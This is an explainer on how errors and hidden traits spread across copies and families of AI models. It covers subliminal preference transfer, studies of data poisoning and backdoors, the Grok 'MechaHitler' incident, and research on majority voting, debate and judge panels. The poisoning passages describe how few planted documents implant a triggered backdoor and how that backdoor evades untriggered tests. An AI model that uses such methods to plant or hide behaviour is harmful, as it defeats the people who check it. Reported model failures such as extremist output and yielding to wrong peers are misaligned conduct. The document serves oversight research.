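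Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model that favors something, such as Catholicism, answers everyday requests. Filters remove every answer that refers to it, but students from other families still acquire the preference. In the Catholicism data, Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence". A newer model used as the filter rejected about half of a sample of these answers, compared with 2% of the others. In a single run, students trained on data that passed this stricter filter named Catholicism about half as often. Part of the preference therefore seems to be carried by the text's meaning, which any model can pick up.

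If several developers train on text from one popular model, a preference in that text could shift all their models in the same direction. A signal hidden in numbers would mainly affect models with the same starting weights as the model that generated the numbers, so a model from another family would be a better check on it.

If a student model has picked up a preference for owls from its teacher, comparing copies of the student with each other won't reveal it, and neither will comparing the student with the teacher, because they all share it. A company that uses a large model to train a smaller one and then to grade it would be making the second comparison. The preference does show up when the student is compared with its own base model, or with a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt. Cloud and colleagues used both baselines, and they knew which trait to ask about.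 Even with a suitable baseline and a known trait, the wording of the question matters. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

Favourite animals are simple traits, and the *Nature* paper lists this as a limitation. Feng and colleagues also tested a conditional habit. Their teacher answered in French when a question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in number sequences. With some adapter sizes, they picked up the French habit but answered all other questions almost entirely in English. Students whose weights could all change freely did not learn the habit.

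### A few documents in the training data

A *backdoor* is a habit that appears only under a particular condition, called its *trigger*. An attacker can try to create one by *poisoning* the training data, which means planting documents in it. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

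Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to make a model write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

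The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for a 600-million-parameter model. The same small set of documents could therefore affect both a developer's small and large models, and comparing them would not necessarily expose the attack.

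The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. Experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo gave a similar result.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors like these, which trigger low-stakes behaviour. Further training on clean text weakened one of them. Souly and colleagues did not determine whether a backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

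In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) trained models of three sizes on web text of which 0.1% was poisoned to plant a behaviour that a trigger would set off. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out computer commands. The planted behaviour survived, and it was stronger in the larger models. Tests without the trigger showed almost no sign of it. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. The poisoned models never produced the planted behaviour on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks.

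An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines public discussion areas on websites, where anyone can add text to somebody else's page. It presents a way to estimate how much of this text remains after developers crawl the web and clean the results, and concludes that poisoning this way is feasible. Many developers collect text from the same public web, so one planted document could end up in the training data of several otherwise unrelated models.

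Shared fine-tuning data can have a similar effect. *PoisonForge* (2026) fine-tuned twelve models from several families on data that included ten poisoned examples, 1% of the total, intended to make a model mention a chosen entity when it performed a particular task. This succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, and eleven of the twelve models had a success rate above 70% in at least one configuration. The mentions seldom spread to other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original. Models from different developers might therefore agree on an inserted mention if they were all fine-tuned on the same poisoned data.

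Comparing copies of a poisoned model can reveal the fault only when the trigger is present, and even then the result depends on how the copies misbehave. Five copies that print random gibberish will each print something different, so a comparison would flag them. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Five copies with that backdoor would all answer in German, and their answers might agree perfectly.

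One comparison that does work is to give a model the same prompts with and without the trigger, as Souly and colleagues did. Another is to give triggered prompts to a model trained on clean data. When Hu and colleagues did this, the clean models never produced the planted behaviour. Both methods require knowing the trigger, which the researchers had chosen themselves. A developer with a poisoned model would first have to discover it.

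### Instructions and software around the model

A fault can also reach every copy without any change to the weights. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that its behaviour changed because of an update to code upstream of the chatbot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that, according to xAI, the update added an outdated instruction to the system prompt. The instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones.

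Two copies of Grok with the same faulty prompt could have agreed with each other, so comparing them might not have exposed the fault. Tests on neutral questions might also have missed it, since the instruction caused harm when Grok had an extremist post to mirror. Running the same model on such posts with the old and new prompts would probably have shown the change. Instead, the fault was discovered through Grok's public replies, which xAI paused.

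Software faults do not always reach every copy. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude reported degraded or inconsistent responses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that the reports at first looked like normal variation, but Anthropic traced them to three bugs in the systems that run the model. These systems used three hardware platforms, and the bugs lowered quality only intermittently. Sending the same questions many times and comparing the responses could therefore have helped reveal the faults, as it can halfway through a staged update. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes and deployed countermeasures by 12 September.

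In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had to untangle three more faults, this time in the software around its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* deals mainly with Claude Code, a tool in which the company's models write and edit software. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the tool's system prompt to make the models less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

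While investigating user complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests than before. In one test, the new line lowered performance by 3% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

Comparing copies of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code would not have shown the drop. Neither would comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 under the new prompt, because both had lost 3% and the gap between them was unchanged. An older model can help reveal a fault in the weights, but it can reveal a fault in the prompt only if it also keeps its old prompt. Removing one line at a time works because it changes the prompt while keeping the model the same. The test set also mattered, since Anthropic's original tests had made the right comparisons but did not detect the drop.

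Two other changes had already affected users by then. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered the models' default amount of reasoning before answering, to shorten long waits. Results were only slightly weaker in internal tests, but users found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing reasoning at every later turn, so the models had less and less record of why they had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.

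The three changes each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found this hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Its staff did not initially reproduce the problems, partly because an unrelated change to how the tool displays reasoning hid the memory bug in most sessions. The company credited users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. It now plans to have more staff use the exact version customers receive.

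The memory bug had also passed several human and automated code reviews. Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to its automated reviewer again, together with the surrounding code needed to understand them. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

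## How much does agreement among copies of one model prove?

Copies of a model have the same weights, so a question that one copy gets wrong may lead the others to the same wrong answer, even without a faulty update or prompt. How much their agreement proves depends on how often the model repeats the same error across samples. Researchers have measured this mainly with questions whose answers they knew, so most of their figures concern wrong answers, not misbehaviour such as flattery.

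### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Repeated sampling works well for detecting answers that a model makes up afresh each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call these answers *confabulations*. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

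Their method samples ten answers and groups them by meaning, placing two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes the *semantic entropy*, which in its simplest form is

−Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, however much their wording differs. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69. High entropy suggests that the model is making its answer up.

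Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method, semantic entropy, does not help when a model's answers are "systematically bad", for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of such misconceptions, and reported an AUROC of only 0.58. Wrong answers varied slightly more than right ones (average entropy 0.115 versus 0.060), but the difference was too small to be of much use.

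Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define repeated errors strictly. They have a model answer a question with the randomness switched off. If the answer is wrong, they sample 15 more answers with some randomness. The error is *self-consistent* if all 16 answers mean the same thing, and *inconsistent* if even one differs.

In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Larger models were therefore more accurate overall, but repeated sampling could expose a smaller share of their remaining errors.

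Tan and colleagues also tested four ways of detecting errors. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions are typical:

| Method | What it measures | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the model found the words of its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to "true" when asked about its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
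| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning across ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | Patterns in the model's internal activity, learned from labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy went from second best to worse than guessing. Self-consistent errors hardly vary, by definition, while some correct answers do, so the method tends to rate the errors as slightly safer than correct answers. The probe held up best, but it needs examples already marked right or wrong. Adding the internal activity of a second model raised its score on self-consistent errors to 0.87.

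### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Many systems use the share of samples that agree as a confidence score, accepting an answer automatically if, say, 80% of samples give it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined this practice using coursework by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The participants collected 265,000 answers, drawing 50 per question from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

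For each combination of model, prompt style and question set, Ding calculated the rank correlation between the level of agreement and whether the majority answer was correct. The twelve correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so agreement was some evidence of correctness in every case, but not strong evidence.

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models and the most consistent on GPQA, had the weakest correlation. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the GPQA results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. That is only slightly below the 52% error rate for its majority answers overall.

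Copies of GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on about 83% of the questions their majority got right, but also on about 71% of those it got wrong. By Bayes' rule, seeing that much agreement multiplies the odds that the majority answer is right by 83/71, or about 1.2. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, the shares were about 73% and 39%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. The same level of agreement can therefore be much stronger evidence for some models and prompts than for others.

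Many of GPT-4.1's errors were not accidents of one run. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who tested the model got at least 80% agreement with at most 30% of samples correct, although the participants had written their own prompts. (Ding notes that a minority of the questions seem ambiguous or have a faulty answer key.)

Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and ran two of the models again. GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although these figures are uncertain with so few questions. Both models chose option D only about 15–16% of the time, whatever it contained, though it was correct for a quarter of the questions in the original order. Fifty samples given the options in the same order share this bias, so their agreement cannot reveal it, but shuffling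 the options between samples could.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, but Ding found a similar pattern in newer Anthropic models, using a small test of 48 GPQA questions with only ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, and was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

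Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems of similar AI agents, suggests treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel situations as a potential warning sign. Ding's results support checking such answers, but they do not suggest that agreement is a sign of error, since all twelve correlations were positive. A rule that stopped sampling once a consensus emerged also saved computation, using 60% fewer samples without increasing the error rate.

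Majority voting lowers accuracy on a problem when a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single samples with majority votes on 198 GPQA problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for a small Qwen model and on 65.7% for a small Llama model. These losses don't show up in average accuracy, which rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few problems improved by as much as 66 or 70 percentage points.

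Ding did not study models trained to reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every question in five benchmarks eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off. Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question would match. If three of five wrong answers are the same and the other two are each different, 3 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.3.

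Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. On GPQA, for example, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The increase also appeared when Althoubi compared only questions on which both modes made at least two errors, so a difference in which questions the reasoning mode failed does not fully explain it.

With reasoning on, wrong answers were more likely to agree, but they were also rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to samples that seemed more confident. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

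### Why independent samples are not independent evidence

Samples can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this explains the wrong majorities in Ding's data. For each question, the researchers used the other participants' runs to estimate how often the model gave each wrong answer, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. The simulated votes reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in GPT-4.1 models' wrong majorities on GPQA, and 59–78% on AIME. On AIME, letting the preferred wrong answers differ between runs more than accounted for the remaining agreement.

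In five newer open models that Zhang and colleagues sampled themselves, treating the votes as independent accounted for essentially all of the agreement. So a stable preference for one wrong answer is enough to produce a confident wrong majority, though the analysis does not show where that preference comes from.

A study of rough numerical estimates makes the distinction more precise. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used *Fermi questions*, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2. For a given model, each answer's error is

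e = μ + c + u,

where μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the additional error it makes on average on this question, and u is the distance of this particular answer from the model's average answer to the question.

The values of u for two copies answering the same question were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03 for the different models. In this sense the copies really were independent. Yet across questions, their total errors had a correlation of 0.906. As for a panel of judges with a shared error, this correlation is the portion of the error variance that comes from c:

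Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u)).

It is high because the models' average answers were often far from the truth, while individual answers stayed close to those averages.

Suppose the true value is 1 million, but a model's answers cluster around 100 million, mostly between 50 and 200 million. If the first answer is 150 million, the second is no more likely than before to be above 100 million, but it will almost certainly also be far above 1 million. The answers are independent for someone who already knows how the model typically answers this question, but not for someone trying to find the true value.

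Independent sampling guarantees only that the answers are unrelated once the model and the question are fixed, whereas independent evidence requires their errors to be unrelated given the truth. If the shop from the earlier sections asks its updated assistant about returns 50 times, it learns very reliably that the assistant's answer is 14 days, but the fiftieth answer adds almost no information about the shop's real policy.

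In the Fermi study, the error of a team of 30 copies was lower than that of a single copy by a median of only 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If each model's answers had centred on the true value, the same teams would have reduced the error by 74–79%. With a correlation of 0.906, the formula for the effective number of votes shows that 30 copies are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1, independent answers.

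Making the copies disagree more did not help much either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič increased the randomness of sampling in four models, the typical spread between copies more than quadrupled, from 0.10 to 0.44 powers of ten. But the copies' error as a group changed by about 1% at most, because their answers still scattered around much the same wrong value.

Averaging helps when scatter is a larger part of the error. On a separate set of 15 questions about the number of objects in containers, teams of gpt-oss-20b copies reduced their error by 21.7%. The study did not include large commercial models and switched off extended reasoning, so its figures may not apply to today's strongest systems.

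### When copies read each other's answers

When copies answer separately, any disagreement is at least visible. In *debate*, agents read each other's answers and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. This can correct mistakes but can also spread them, and agents that agree afterwards may just have copied one another.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated the effect of reading other answers from the effect of thinking again. Three copies of a model answered each question and then revised their answers over three rounds, seeing either each other's responses or only their own. The researchers used three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters.

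Debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points over a simple vote on the first answers in two models. In the third, the gain was 0.5 points and might have been chance. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after the copies had revised their answers alone. Of the groups that started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, 73–83% settled on the initial majority's answer.

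This explains how debate can change many individual answers but have little effect on accuracy. A copy that joins the majority doesn't change the result of the vote, which can improve only if a minority persuades the majority. If two of three copies are wrong and the third joins them, the vote is still wrong, and the disagreement that was the only sign of a problem is gone.

*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with plain voting among copies of Qwen3-8B with different personas. On four mathematics benchmarks, debate averaged 65.3% accuracy and voting 65.2%. On four sets of general and scientific questions, debate averaged 65.5% and voting 68.2%. Debate used seven to eight times as much text as voting.

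An earlier study by Choi and colleagues, described in *Minority Sentinel* (2026), found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and independent answering when both methods combined the answers in the same way. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a controlled study with logic puzzles, agents that started in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time. But pressure from a wrong majority made agents less likely to correct themselves.

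In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer under pressure from peers. They used questions that a model had already answered correctly on its own, such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Three scripted "peers" then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer in 8% of cases, Gemma-4-E4B in 25%, Qwen3.6-27B in 39% and Llama 3.1 8B in 90%. With a single peer, the models switched in only 0–10% of cases. Because the peers were always wrong, these rates show how easily each model yields, not how often debate goes wrong in practice.

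Models switched to their peers' answer far more often when they couldn't see their own earlier answer. Qwen3.5-4B switched in 8% of cases when it could see that answer and in 89% when Ni and Zou hid it. Even when models switched with their earlier answer hidden, Ni and Zou found traces in all four models' internal activity of the fact linking the question to the correct answer (Spain, in this example). Models can therefore vote unanimously for one answer while still containing information that would have supported a different one.

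The explanations that agents write after reading their peers' responses don't necessarily show independent checking. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the others' responses, before writing any reasoning. Among the agents that changed their answer in debate, 49–65% already gave the new answer they would eventually settle on, compared with 13–35% when agents revised alone.

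Longer debates leave copies even less independent. In twelve-round debates run by Batra and colleagues, about 94–99% of the groups that disagreed at the start were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% of groups whose copies revised alone. Three debating copies were then equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three copies that had revised alone.

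Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same loss of disagreement in numerical estimates. After three rounds of debate among five copies, the typical spread of their answers shrank by 93%, but the error they shared stayed at 2.64 powers of ten. Team error fell slightly, but in a second set of runs, copies that revised without seeing each other's answers improved at least as much.

Debate is more useful when one agent knows something that the others do not. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave false information to some agents in a group. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a vote, and on an ethics benchmark it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent persuaded agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. When misinformed agents were the majority, debate did better than voting. On one benchmark, a single correctly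 informed agent produced 48–81% of the improvement that three did. That agent helped by adding new information, which more copies with the same weights and documents would not have supplied.

The order of the steps also matters, because debate removes disagreement that a later check could have used. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven judges, in this case different models, decide whether computer programs were correct. Among the programs that Shu could follow through every round, the share with a unanimous verdict rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. At least one judge dissented in about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions before the debate, but after three rounds every wrong decision was unanimous.

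Unanimity rose about 80% as much when the judges looked again without seeing each other's verdicts, so even a second look can hide useful disagreement. Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running part of each program's test suite. Before the debate, this changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, each time from wrong to right, but after one round of debate it changed none.

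## Do different models make independent mistakes?

A model from another developer has different weights, so it may not repeat the errors that copies of one model share. How well it works as an independent check depends on how often it still makes the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this by comparing models' wrong answers on exam questions, judging tasks and computer programs.

Two models can fail on the same question without giving the same answer, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses two measures. *Joint failure* is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. *Error agreement* is the chance that they give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. Comparing the models' answers misses an error only when both give the same wrong answer. Suppose at least one of two models errs on 20 questions,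 both err on 10 of those, and they give the same wrong answer on 6. Joint failure is 50%, error agreement is 60%, and the comparison misses the errors on 6 of the 20 questions, or 30%. On yes/no questions, error agreement is always 100% because there is only one wrong answer.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used two public leaderboards, one from the company Hugging Face with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On Helm, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where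 most questions had ten options, the average was 42% and the chance level was 12.7%. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard matched more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A user who checked one against the other would have learned almost nothing, and could not have guessed this from their names.

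Models from the same developer agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points more often on Helm. According to the study's regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agree on errors more often, by about 5 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 13.5 points on Helm, even if they come from different developers.

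Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers subtract the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.247/0.347, or about 0.71. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.)

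Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions.

Shared errors also distort the scores that models give one another. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key. Wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct, so weaker models scored too high. Models better than the judge scored too low, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without a key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a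 multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%). For all nine judges, a model's score rose with its similarity to the judge, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

### What a panel of different models adds

Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. Individual models were wrong on 28–36% of the pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models' votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

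All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, which leaves 29 unanimous errors. If the judges had made independent mistakes, about 99.98% of their unanimous answers would have been right. On the other 22 of the 51 items, the judges split between the two wrong labels, so a check for disagreement would have flagged them. About half of the confusions on the 51 items came from judges seeing a contradiction where most people saw none, which suggests a shared tendency more than nine separate mistakes.

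The majority was right on only 63.1% of the items on which any judge dissented, so unanimity was still informative. But voting added little, since the panel's majority was right on 72.0% of all items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On three further datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although a user would need labelled examples to identify that judge. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

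Models also made the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

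### When every model is wrong

When no model has the right answer, no way of choosing among their answers can help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* measured how often this happened across 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, a co-failure rate of 0.052, so a vote among them could be right on at most 94.8% of the problems.

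The study then fitted a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that links many variables through their pairwise correlations alone, to the measured correlations of all the pairs. The model predicted a co-failure rate of 0.023, less than half the observed rate. Seventeen problems are few, but even the lower end of the observed rate's 95% confidence interval (0.030 to 0.081) is above the prediction.

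A simple model explains how such a gap can arise. Suppose a share π of problems defeats every model, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability α. The co-failure rate of m models is then

π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

With π = 0.05 and α = 0.2, two models are both wrong on 8.8% of problems, three on 5.8%, and ten on almost exactly 5%. Adding models removes the independent errors but leaves the 5%, whereas in the Gaussian model the rate keeps falling towards zero as the group grows. The data fit the shared-fault account. In randomly chosen pairs of models, the observed and predicted rates matched, but in the full set of 67 the observed rate was about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the average correlation.

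Multiple-choice tests can hide the problem. On 130 science questions from GPQA with answer options, there was none that all 52 models tested got wrong. The study then put 79 GPQA questions to models without the options, and every model was wrong on 10 of them, although with options none of the 79 had defeated them all. With four options and dozens of models, some model is likely to hit the right answer by luck. (A panel of five language models graded the free-text answers, so grading errors may account for some of the 10.)

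Dozens of models can all be wrong without agreeing with one another. On an open-ended mathematics problem, they may give many different wrong numbers, and comparing their answers would then reveal a problem. The co-failure rate limits what voting can achieve, but it does not measure how often the models give the same wrong answer, so that comparing them misses the error.

### Does it help to choose another family?

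Developers often pick a checker from a different model family, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, using probes trained on labelled claims to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

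Pairing models from different families helps so little because correlated errors account for only part of false agreement, and the rest is chance overlap. Among the three families with more than one model, pairing across families cut the correlated part from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims with the first probe. The chance part was 4.9% within families and 5.1% across them. Without any correlation, both checkers in a pair would still have accepted about 5% of false claims, and only lower error rates can reduce that share.

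When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size, they could no longer distinguish the remaining gain from pairing different model families from chance. The rate of false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. Testing a particular pair on labelled claims is therefore much more informative than knowing which families the two models belong to.

Kohli's judges showed a similarly small family effect. Error correlation averaged about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families left 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 that seven judges with the panel's average correlation would provide.

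### Programs written separately

Engineers asked whether programmers make independent mistakes long before language models existed. N-version programming takes a majority vote on the outputs of separately written programs, so it relies on the programs failing on different inputs.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program without communicating. The program decided from radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

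*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems, running 23 models between them, wrote versions in Python, Rust and Pascal from the original specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On the million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

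From each program's failure rate, the researchers calculated that two or more programs would fail together on about 115 inputs if their failures were independent, but they counted 429 such inputs. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs, including pairs from different agents and in different languages. Most shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger.

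Even so, voting reduced failures when Ron and colleagues took the majority output of each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

A rough reconstruction from the published figures shows how both results can hold. The worst program failed 10,469 times, which contributes about 218 to the average of 387 failures across the 48 programs. Eighteen other programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and no three programs failed together more than 419 times. If those 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, that fault would add 18 × 419 / 48, or about 157, to the average, leaving only about 12 for all other failures.

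A group of three fails on those 419 inputs if at least two of its members have the shared fault. Since 18 of the 48 programs have it, 5,406 of the possible groups, or 31%, fail on these inputs. That gives an average of 131 failures per group, which matches what the researchers observed. Voting removes nearly all the failures caused by faults found in only one program, but it reduces those from the shared fault only from an average of 157 per program to 131 per group.

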